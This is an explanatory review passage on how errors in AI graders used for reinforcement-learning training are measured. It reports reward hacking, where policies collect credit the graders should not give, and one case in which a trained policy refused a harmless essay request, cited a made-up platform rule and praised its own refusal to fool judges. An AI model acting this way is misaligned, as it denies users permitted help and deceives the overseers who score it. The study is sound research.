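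A reference needs the same scrutiny because it is also applied to new kinds of response as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, so it shows that error rates can change a lot, but not that they do in every training run.

### Building and calibrating a panel

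Mahmoud and colleagues built their reference from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three frontier models made by different companies. Each received the same grading instructions, prompts, responses and rubrics as the training grader. The program also combined the verdicts with the same formula, so a difference between the reference reward and the training reward has to come from the verdicts.

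To calibrate the panel, they compared it with medical and science experts, who had given about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain. They reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and averaging it over both verdicts means a grader cannot do well by always giving the more common one.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
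| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| All three, counting only unanimous rejections as "fail" | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training grader | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The panel members' agreement with the experts, 79.4 to 81.3, is similar to the agreement between human graders that other rubric benchmarks report. This supports using the panel to check GPT-4o-mini, but gives much less support for using it to check GPT-OSS-120B, which matches the experts about as well as the panel does. When the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, the calibration gives little reason to assume the panel is right.

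The experts also labelled responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under rubrics from a different collection. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this tests how well the panel grades in general, not how accurately it grades responses from their own policies. Nobody has published the panel's agreement with experts on late-checkpoint responses, which would be more relevant.

A panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that a response meets and correctly rejects 90% of those it fails, and suppose their errors are independent:

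| Rule for rejecting a criterion | Met criteria wrongly rejected | Unmet criteria caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least two judges reject | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three reject | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Mahmoud and colleagues used majority votes to rank candidate graders before training, because ranking needs a verdict on every criterion and mistakes in both directions count. When measuring how much undeserved credit the policy collected, they counted credit as undeserved only if all three judges rejected the criterion. This misses some undeserved credit but seldom includes deserved credit, so they describe the resulting exploitation rates as lower bounds. The rates are lower bounds only if the three judges are rarely wrong together.

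### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is still expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it is inclined to write when it cannot.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and sampled 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. They computed the average log-probability per token of each response twice, once with the rubric still in the instructions ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once with only the user's prompt ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference over all $N = 300$ prompts and $K = 10$ responses:

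$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right)$$

If a response has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it, its difference is −0.4. Removing the rubric makes a typical token about two-thirds as likely, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown the rubric, $\Delta$ rises towards zero.

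Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the position of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. In tests with three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. This improvement is small, but measuring the gap takes little compute.

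The gap could also close because the responses written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel score these responses in both weak-grader runs and found that the scores were stable, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. The untrained medical model already scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, which is higher than it scored without the rubric after any amount of training.

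The measure can show that progress has stalled, but not why. Progress might stop because the policy has found mistakes in the grader, because the program combines verdicts badly, or because the policy has learned what it can. The measure also misses specification error, since a policy that perfectly absorbed a bad rubric would have a gap of zero. In the strong-grader runs, the gap kept closing although judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

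### When the reference makes the grader's mistakes

The finding that nine frontier judges carry about two votes' worth of information comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and correlated these errors between models. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ was 0.391. A formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

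$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6, so adding similar judges would never make this panel equivalent to three independent votes.

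All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs each came from two different companies. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy. Some items are ambiguous enough that the human majority is debatable, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

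Newer, more accurate models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a bank of six frontier judges raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. Yet the mixed bank's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%), so a gain in independence does not always justify a loss of accuracy.

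A low correlation between judges' votes does not guarantee that the majority is reliable either. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a subgroup of judges was often wrong together. The correlation between votes fell and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

Neither study used rubrics, so the correlation within Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is unknown. If it were also 0.56, the three judges in the earlier voting example would unanimously reject between 2% and 6% of the criteria that a response meets, instead of 0.1%. An exploitation rate would then no longer be a safe lower bound.

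Errors shared between the reference and the training grader are more dangerous, because training rewards outputs that exploit them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policies whose scores from the gold judge kept rising were fooling it. These policies were trained with small judges that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. One policy, asked for an essay on good habits, refused and claimed that platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a line announcing the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule banning exactly what the user had requested. All 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected used this strategy, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter it did not work.

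The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to the baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed a small model above Gemini 2.5. When Liu and colleagues trained the small judges without the gold judge's reasoning, policies still learned to hack them, but the gold judge gave the results low scores. Training on that reasoning had made the small judges more like the gold judge, which hid the hacking from it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a milder version of this problem when a judge from the training grader's own family detected a smaller decline in medical answers than an outside judge did.

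For attribution, a shared mistake does more than hide part of the gap. Take the fever response from earlier, with its reward of 1.0, correct score of 0.5 and doctors' rating of 0.3. Suppose the reference, like the grader, accepts the vague mention of babies and doctors as the emergency warning:

| Reference's verdict on the warning | Measured grader error | Measured specification error |
|---|---|---|
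| Correctly rejects it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Accepts it, like the grader | 0 | 0.7 |

The total is still 0.7, because the doctors' rating has not changed, but all of it is now attributed to specification. The developer would therefore rewrite the rubric even though most of the error came from the grader. If a model replaced the doctors and gave too much credit for the same vague sentence, the total would shrink as well. If the reference is too strict where the grader is correct, it inflates the measured grader error instead.

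The most practical protection is a small set of expert labels on responses from late checkpoints. The set has to include criteria on which the grader and the reference agree, because checking only their disagreements cannot reveal mistakes they share. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted sample, and their own methods needed about 100 labels. If experts rejected 9 of 100 credits that both the grader and the reference had approved, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to compare neighbouring checkpoints, but experts would notice a strategy that had spread to every output, like the fake refusals, in the first few responses.

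## Testing the grader by re-grading the same responses

A developer who has a reference can use it to measure grader error. The reference judges the responses that the training grader has already scored, under the same rubric, and the same program turns its verdicts into a score. If $\hat g$ stands for the reference's verdicts, the two scores differ by

$$R - R^{\text{ref}} = f(g) - f(\hat g)$$

Only the verdicts have changed, so the difference between the scores is grader error, to the extent that the reference can be trusted. It equals the grader term of the three-part equation if the program combines verdicts as the designers intended. A bug in the program would affect both scores, and if it affected them unequally, some of its effect could be mistaken for grader error.

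Mistakes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in the score. Suppose the grader credits a fever response with an emergency warning it lacks (weight 5) and overlooks the dose (3) and the advice on fluids (2) that it does include. Both the grader's score and the correct score are 0.5, although all three verdicts are wrong, so it helps to compare individual verdicts as well as scores.

### A weak grader and a strong one

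Mahmoud and colleagues first re-graded responses from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each candidate grader's verdicts with the majority vote of their panel of three frontier models.

| Grader | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False positives: medical | False positives: science | False negatives: medical | False negatives: science |
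|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each domain add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts. The error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ defined earlier are shares of the unmet and the met cases. We can estimate them roughly for the untrained model's medical responses, which the panel gave an average score of about 0.25. If a quarter of the criteria were met, GPT-4o-mini credited about 14% of the unmet ones (10.3/75) and missed about 27% of the met ones (6.8/25). Its false positives outnumber its false negatives only because most criteria were unmet.

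Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel about twice as often as its members disagreed with each other, and GPT-4o-mini did so four to eight times as often.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and trained a policy with each in both domains. Within a domain, the two runs differed only in the grader, so comparing the two policies shows how the choice of grader affected training. Re-grading one policy's responses measures the grader's mistakes on those responses.

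### How much of the new credit is undeserved

To follow the grader's mistakes through training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that the policy has just gained. For prompt $i$ and criterion $k$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel rejects:

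$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

Here is an invented case with one prompt, the fever question:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader at step 100 | Grader at step 125 | Panel members rejecting at step 125 | New credit | Undeserved new credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency warning | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Dose | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
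| Fluids | 2 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The credit for fluids is also undeserved, but it doesn't count because the grader had already given it at step 100. Mahmoud and colleagues exclude such credit to remove mistakes that the grader was making before training began. The actual calculation pools 300 prompts per domain.

| Domain | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
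|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter policy with one of 14 or 32 billion gave much the same result in the medical run with the weak grader. All three policies started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so small policy size is not the cause.

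The effect on the policy was smaller than these percentages suggest. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy later lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, but the scores in their table (0.214 before training, 0.293 at the peak and 0.277 at step 450) give a loss of 19%. The strong-grader policy scored 0.316 at step 450, so the weak-grader policy's peak fell short of that score by more than the policy later lost.

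Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for random variation between training runs. In the weak-grader medical case, the use of three policy sizes partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. Nobody has repeated the science runs or the strong-grader runs, and a gap of 0.04 between two single runs could be partly due to chance.

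### Level and growth

The weak grader's rates were already 39% and 63% in the first window, when the policy had had little time to discover the grader's weaknesses. Much of that level probably has nothing to do with learning, because the policy writes a new response at every checkpoint and verdicts change even if the policy doesn't. The grader gives some new false credits as others disappear, and it gives some deserved credits that it had missed before.

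The figures from before training show roughly how large this effect is. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini gave 10.3 false credits for every 6.8 credits it wrongly withheld. If both kinds of mistake appear and disappear equally often, about 60% of the new credit they generate is undeserved (10.3/17.1). For science the figure is 82% (19.8/24.2). Real improvement lowers the rate below these values by adding new credit that is deserved.

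The rate can therefore climb just because real improvement has run out. The panel's medical score rose by 0.05 in the first 50 steps and hardly at all after step 250. When fewer deserved credits are added, the undeserved share rises even if false credits appear no faster than before. The flat rates under GPT-OSS-120B don't settle whether this is the cause, because those policies kept improving for longer.

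Total false credit is better evidence of growth than the exploitation rate, because random turnover leaves the total roughly constant. In both weak-grader runs, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had stopped rising, so false credit must have been accumulating. Yang and colleagues measure the total directly with the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training grader credits and the stronger judge rejects, no matter when the credit first appeared. In their ordinary runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 40% on HealthBench-Hard and 37% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, between steps 400 and 600. The exploitation rate is more useful for finding which criteria have just begun to receive false credit.

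### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the grader's and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong. Clustering these sentences produced three main groups. The examples below are invented.

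| Failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the dose and the minimum time between doses | Gives the dose only |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Warns against exceeding the daily maximum | "Use the medicine sensibly" |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | States that aspirin is unsafe for children | "Some medicines don't suit everyone" |

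In most of the compound cases (32.9% of the total), the response had only one of two required things. Lists with too few items made up only about 3%. The most common mistake in imprecise matching was accepting any text on the right topic (21.1% of the total).

The weak grader produced about seven times as many cases as the strong one, but the mix of cases was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between domains. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures reflect basic limits of rubric grading rather than blind spots of one model. That may be right, but the labelling could have produced some of the similarity. One model explained every case, and it was told to explain why the grader "was fooled", which presumes that the grader was at fault. It would have recorded an ambiguous criterion as a grader's mistake too.

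We also can't tell from these shares whether compound criteria are especially error-prone without knowing how many of the criteria are compound.

### Compound criteria: grading or drafting?

Under the rule for hard cases, giving credit for a partly met compound criterion is a grader error, because the grader's instructions required every part to be met. But the way the criterion is written may still make the error likely, and rewriting a criterion is often cheaper than paying for a better grader.

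*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tested how criteria were drafted in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. The study replaced each compound criterion worth $P$ points with $N$ separate ones worth $P/N$ each, then had the same grader judge the same responses again. Some of the original criteria required "all of the following" and others "at least one of the following".

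Take a criterion worth 6 points with three parts, of which the response meets two:

| Original wording | Score before splitting | Score after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the following | 6 | 4 |
| All of the following, strict grader | 0 | 4 |
| All of the following, lax grader | 6 | 4 |

In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. Dixit and Hosseini point out that a grader that had just become more lenient or more severe would have moved both in the same direction, so the structure of the criteria must be responsible.

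When a criterion spelled out "all of the following", graders seem to have mostly enforced it. If they had usually given full credit for partial answers, as GPT-4o-mini did in many of Mahmoud and colleagues' cases, splitting the "all of" criteria would have lowered their scores, but the scores rose. Explicit wording might therefore prevent some of the errors, although the comparison is only suggestive because the graders and rubrics differed.

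Splitting a criterion makes each verdict simpler, but it also gives partial answers partial credit, so it does not test the grader alone. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a criterion's author may have intended all-or-nothing scoring. A developer can separate the two effects by having the grader judge each part and then applying the original rule in code, so that the response gets 6 points only if it meets every part. If this removes the false credit, the grader could judge the parts but failed to combine them. If the false credit remains, the grader is misjudging the parts.

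There is good evidence that graders would sometimes still give full credit for partial evidence if compound criteria were removed. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test of 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports and records of coding agents at work. They removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, but accepting fragmentary evidence as full satisfaction was still one of the two main failures they found when they inspected frontier models' errors. The other was adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. The exploitation rate misses this second failure because it counts only credit given.

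Judging too many criteria in one call is another possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders judged all the criteria for a response, about 26 on average, in a single call. In Peng and colleagues' coding records, which average 49,000 tokens, every model tested became less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more. Short medical answers seem much less demanding. When Mahmoud and colleagues had graders judge each criterion separately on their expert-labelled medical set, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

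### How much depends on the panel

Every exploitation rate depends on the panel being right when it is unanimous. This assumption is least certain for GPT-OSS-120B, which matches experts about as well as the panel does. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of its new credit, but some of that credit may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that stronger grading reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The evidence supports the reduction well, but some of the remaining exploitation could be the panel's errors.

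Peng and colleagues' comparison with human labels is somewhat reassuring about frontier judges. On a score that averages accuracy on met and unmet criteria, the best model reached 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding records, compared with 94.5 and 90.5 for human annotators. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 and 77.1, so it trailed the best model by more on the coding records, the harder material.

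Peng and colleagues also compared the errors of GPT-5.4, which is on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, with those of newer versions of the panel's other two models. On average, each pair of models shared 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. Two judges who each erred independently on a random 8% of items would share about 4% of their combined errors, so this overlap is well above chance, though Peng and colleagues call it surprisingly low.

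Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found more shared errors, even between judges of very different designs. They compared ordinary language-model judges with classifiers that return only probabilities, without written reasoning. On HealthBench criteria, three inexpensive language models matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time. Where one of the classifiers was most confidently wrong, the language models made the same mistake in 44% of their verdicts, compared with the 25% expected if the errors were independent.

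An exact reference avoids the problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Because the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, they could compute which features determined each decision. This let them re-score every response with an exact checker during training, while a flawed checker supplied the reward. When the flawed checker was a language model, the policy did about as well as one trained on the exact reward. Checkers with a faulty requirement, such as one that did not penalize citing irrelevant features, did the most damage. The task is narrow and the explanations are short, so the study shows only that an imperfect grader need not cause reward hacking.

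### What re-grading predicts about training

Many developers would like to re-grade a sample before training and simply choose the most accurate grader. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well this works. They screened 52 models as graders on responses to HealthBench, selected 12 for training runs, and measured both agreement and the trained policies' scores with three frontier judges. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard HealthBench questions:

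| Training grader | Agreement with the frontier judges (F1) | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, grading its own policy | about 0.76 | Worse than no training |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | Low, but better than no training |

Of two graders with the same agreement, one produced one of the best policies and the other one of the worst. Very weak graders tended to do harm, and when LFM2 24B graded a smaller policy, the policy's score fell well below its starting point. Re-grading can therefore rule out the worst candidates, but it cannot rank the others. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. In runs that differed only in the grader, a reward from a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a better policy than one from a larger judge, and graders' usefulness in training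 did not exactly follow their accuracy on fixed responses.

Plesner and colleagues also point to a weakness of F1 itself, separate from the change in the policy's responses during training. F1 counts every criterion equally and ignores how responses to the same prompt compare with each other, which is what GRPO learns from. A grader may make many small mistakes and still rank the responses correctly, or make a few mistakes on heavily weighted criteria and reverse the ranking.

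Arunkumar and colleagues directly measure what they call selection error, the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two texts. A developer can estimate it by re-grading several responses to each prompt with any reference grader and counting how often the training grader and the reference rank a pair in opposite orders. Two graders with the same agreement figures on Mahmoud and colleagues' measure could have very different selection errors.

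## Splitting grader variation among judge, wording and item

Re-grading shows that two graders disagree, but seldom why. If 15% of their verdicts differ, the cause could be the models, the wording of their instructions or chance. A developer might replace the model, rewrite the instructions or average several verdicts. To find out which would help, the developer needs a crossed design, in which every judge scores every response under every wording, more than once.

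The usual way to analyse such data is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963. Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that term among the conditions that varied, called facets, such as judges and wordings. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how precise a different design would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied both to 120 essays by learners of Chinese and found two human raters more reliable overall than seven AI raters.

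*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits errors in human labels in much the same way, into those caused by the difficulty of the item, each annotator's stable tendencies, and passing influences such as tiredness.

### A table worked by hand

Suppose two judges score two responses to the fever question, out of 100, under two wordings of the grading instruction. The scores are invented.

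| | Judge 1, wording 1 | Judge 1, wording 2 | Judge 2, wording 1 | Judge 2, wording 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 75 | 73 | 39 | 37 | 56 |
| Response B | 47 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Mean | 61 | 59 | 41 | 39 | 50 |

Judge 1's scores average 60 and judge 2's average 40, so each judge's average is 10 points from the overall mean of 50. The average for each response is 6 points from that mean, and the average for each wording is 1 point from it.

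These three effects don't explain the whole table. Response A is 6 points above the mean and judge 1 is 10 points more generous than average, so judge 1 should give response A about 66. The actual average is 74. The extra 8 points are an interaction, meaning the judge's generosity depends on the response.

| Source | Effect | Effect squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | ±10 | 100 | 50% |
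| Response × judge | ±8 | 64 | 32% |
| Response | ±6 | 36 | 18% |
| Wording | ±1 | 1 | 0.5% |

The squares add up to 201, the variance of the eight scores. The other interactions are zero here. The judges differ in severity, since judge 2 gives lower scores, and they also rank the responses differently. Judge 1 scores response A 28 points above response B, while judge 2 scores B 4 points above A.

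A real study needs repeated runs, because one score per combination of judge, wording and item isn't enough to separate chance from a three-way interaction. It also needs a fitted statistical model to generalize to other judges, since two judges are a very small sample.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, brings this method to AI evaluation under the name total evaluation error, after total survey error. An item here is a prompt together with one response to it. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, the score of item $i$ from judge $m$ under wording $v$ on run $r$ is

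$$Y_{ivm}^{(r)} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \lambda_m + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + \epsilon_{ivm} + \rho_{ivm}^{(r)}$$

The score is the overall mean $\mu$ plus the amounts by which the item ($\alpha$), the wording ($\phi$) and the judge ($\lambda$) each raise or lower it. The terms in brackets are the interactions. The last two terms are the remaining effect of that combination of item, wording and judge, and the run-to-run noise. The model is "mixed" because it treats items and wordings as random draws from larger populations but judges as deliberate choices.

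Messing applied it to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are safe. Four models each answered 36 prompts. Three refusals were dropped, and three judges scored the remaining 141 items.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

Wording matters more than the last row suggests. No wording was much more generous than another on average, but the same change in wording affected judges differently, and this interaction accounts for 12.4% of the variation.

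The judge's share rests on only three judges, which is a weak basis for any variance estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, estimated a severity variance of 0.077 from three models, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Messing's main conclusion still held when any one judge was left out, with the three judge-related terms together making up 68% to 83% of the variance.

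The shares also depend on which wordings count as acceptable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded one wording that did not ask for a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

### Why more items do not help

Once the components are known, a D-study can predict the variance of a benchmark's average score for any number of items $N$, wordings $V$, judges $M$ and runs $R$. Again without temperature, Messing's formula is

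$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\phi}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_\lambda}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\lambda}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi\lambda}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_\epsilon}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{NVMR}$$

The judge term, $\sigma^2_\lambda/M$, does not contain $N$. A judge who is 10 points too generous is still 10 points too generous after a million items. Suppose the item variance is 100, the judge variance is 4, and everything else is zero:

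| Design | Item part | Judge part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 judge | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 items, 1 judge | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |
| 100 items, 2 judges | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding a second judge helps more than adding 9,900 items. The usual confidence interval reflects only the variation between items, so adding items narrows it around the wrong value. Messing ran a simulation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses. With one judge, one wording and 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 78% of the time.

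For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs of each would gain only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Comparing models with one another removes the judge's general severity, but not a judge's preference for particular models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgments and derived the limit this sets on a single judge. Let $\sigma^2_s$ be the variance of real differences between models and $\sigma^2_{sj}$ the variance from judges ranking the models differently. However many items one judge scores, reliability cannot exceed

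$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with only the six current models. Anand concedes that the choice of judges affects how high the ceiling is, but not whether there is one. Asking judges to choose the better of two responses, instead of scoring each one, raised the ceiling to 0.99. However, that method had an order bias, with a model winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

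### Perfect reliability from one repeated prompt

Many developers test a judge by running it twice on the same responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a small pilot in which both runs gave identical scores, for a reliability of 1.000, and points out that this result "would hold regardless of judge quality". In the table above, judge 2 could repeat every score exactly and still rank the two responses in the opposite order to judge 1.

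Caching can hide run-to-run noise. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated requests had initially returned a stored copy of the first answer, so the noise appeared to be zero.

Consistency across a rubric's criteria is no better as a test. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists whose correct verdicts were known by construction. KR-20, a common measure of whether the items on a test rank people similarly, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Yet the model accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent, while rejecting only 0.1% of those present. In Zhu's simulations, making the answers more varied in quality raised KR-20 from about 0.01 to 0.68 at a fixed error rate.

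Varying the wording is more informative, because a judge that always gives the same score under one instruction may give a different score under another. Zhu's simulations recovered the variance due to wording on average, but three wordings were too few to estimate it precisely from any one study.

None of these designs measures correctness, which Messing leaves to comparisons with outside ground truth. If every judge makes the same mistake under every wording, the analysis counts that mistake as a real difference between responses. Kishore built such a mistake into the simulated data by making all three models reward length. Averaging over four wordings and three models gave a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human raters. The bias did not show in either figure, and appeared only when Kishore compared the models' excess scores with the length of the responses. This is a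 serious problem for real judges because their errors are correlated, as described earlier.

Making a judge more consistent can make it less accurate. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed the randomness from a judge's output by always taking its most likely next token. Its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when the same model sampled its output and reasoned at length.

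### Severity, halo and new versions

Education researchers have long known that examiners differ in severity, and the largest audit of this kind found that AI judges differ much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human scores to 30 above. Yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

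On a separate set of English essays, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the scores of two trained raters implied. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' ranking by severity in Portuguese, but changed it more in English.

Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency to let an overall impression influence separate sub-scores. The planned comparison suggested more halo in models than in trained raters. A later check on the same essays and sub-scores reversed that result, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Assigning each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

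Halo would matter for rubrics because it correlates errors across criteria, so they no longer average out over a long list. Mahmoud and colleagues' test of separate calls is mildly reassuring, although it measured agreement with experts and not halo.

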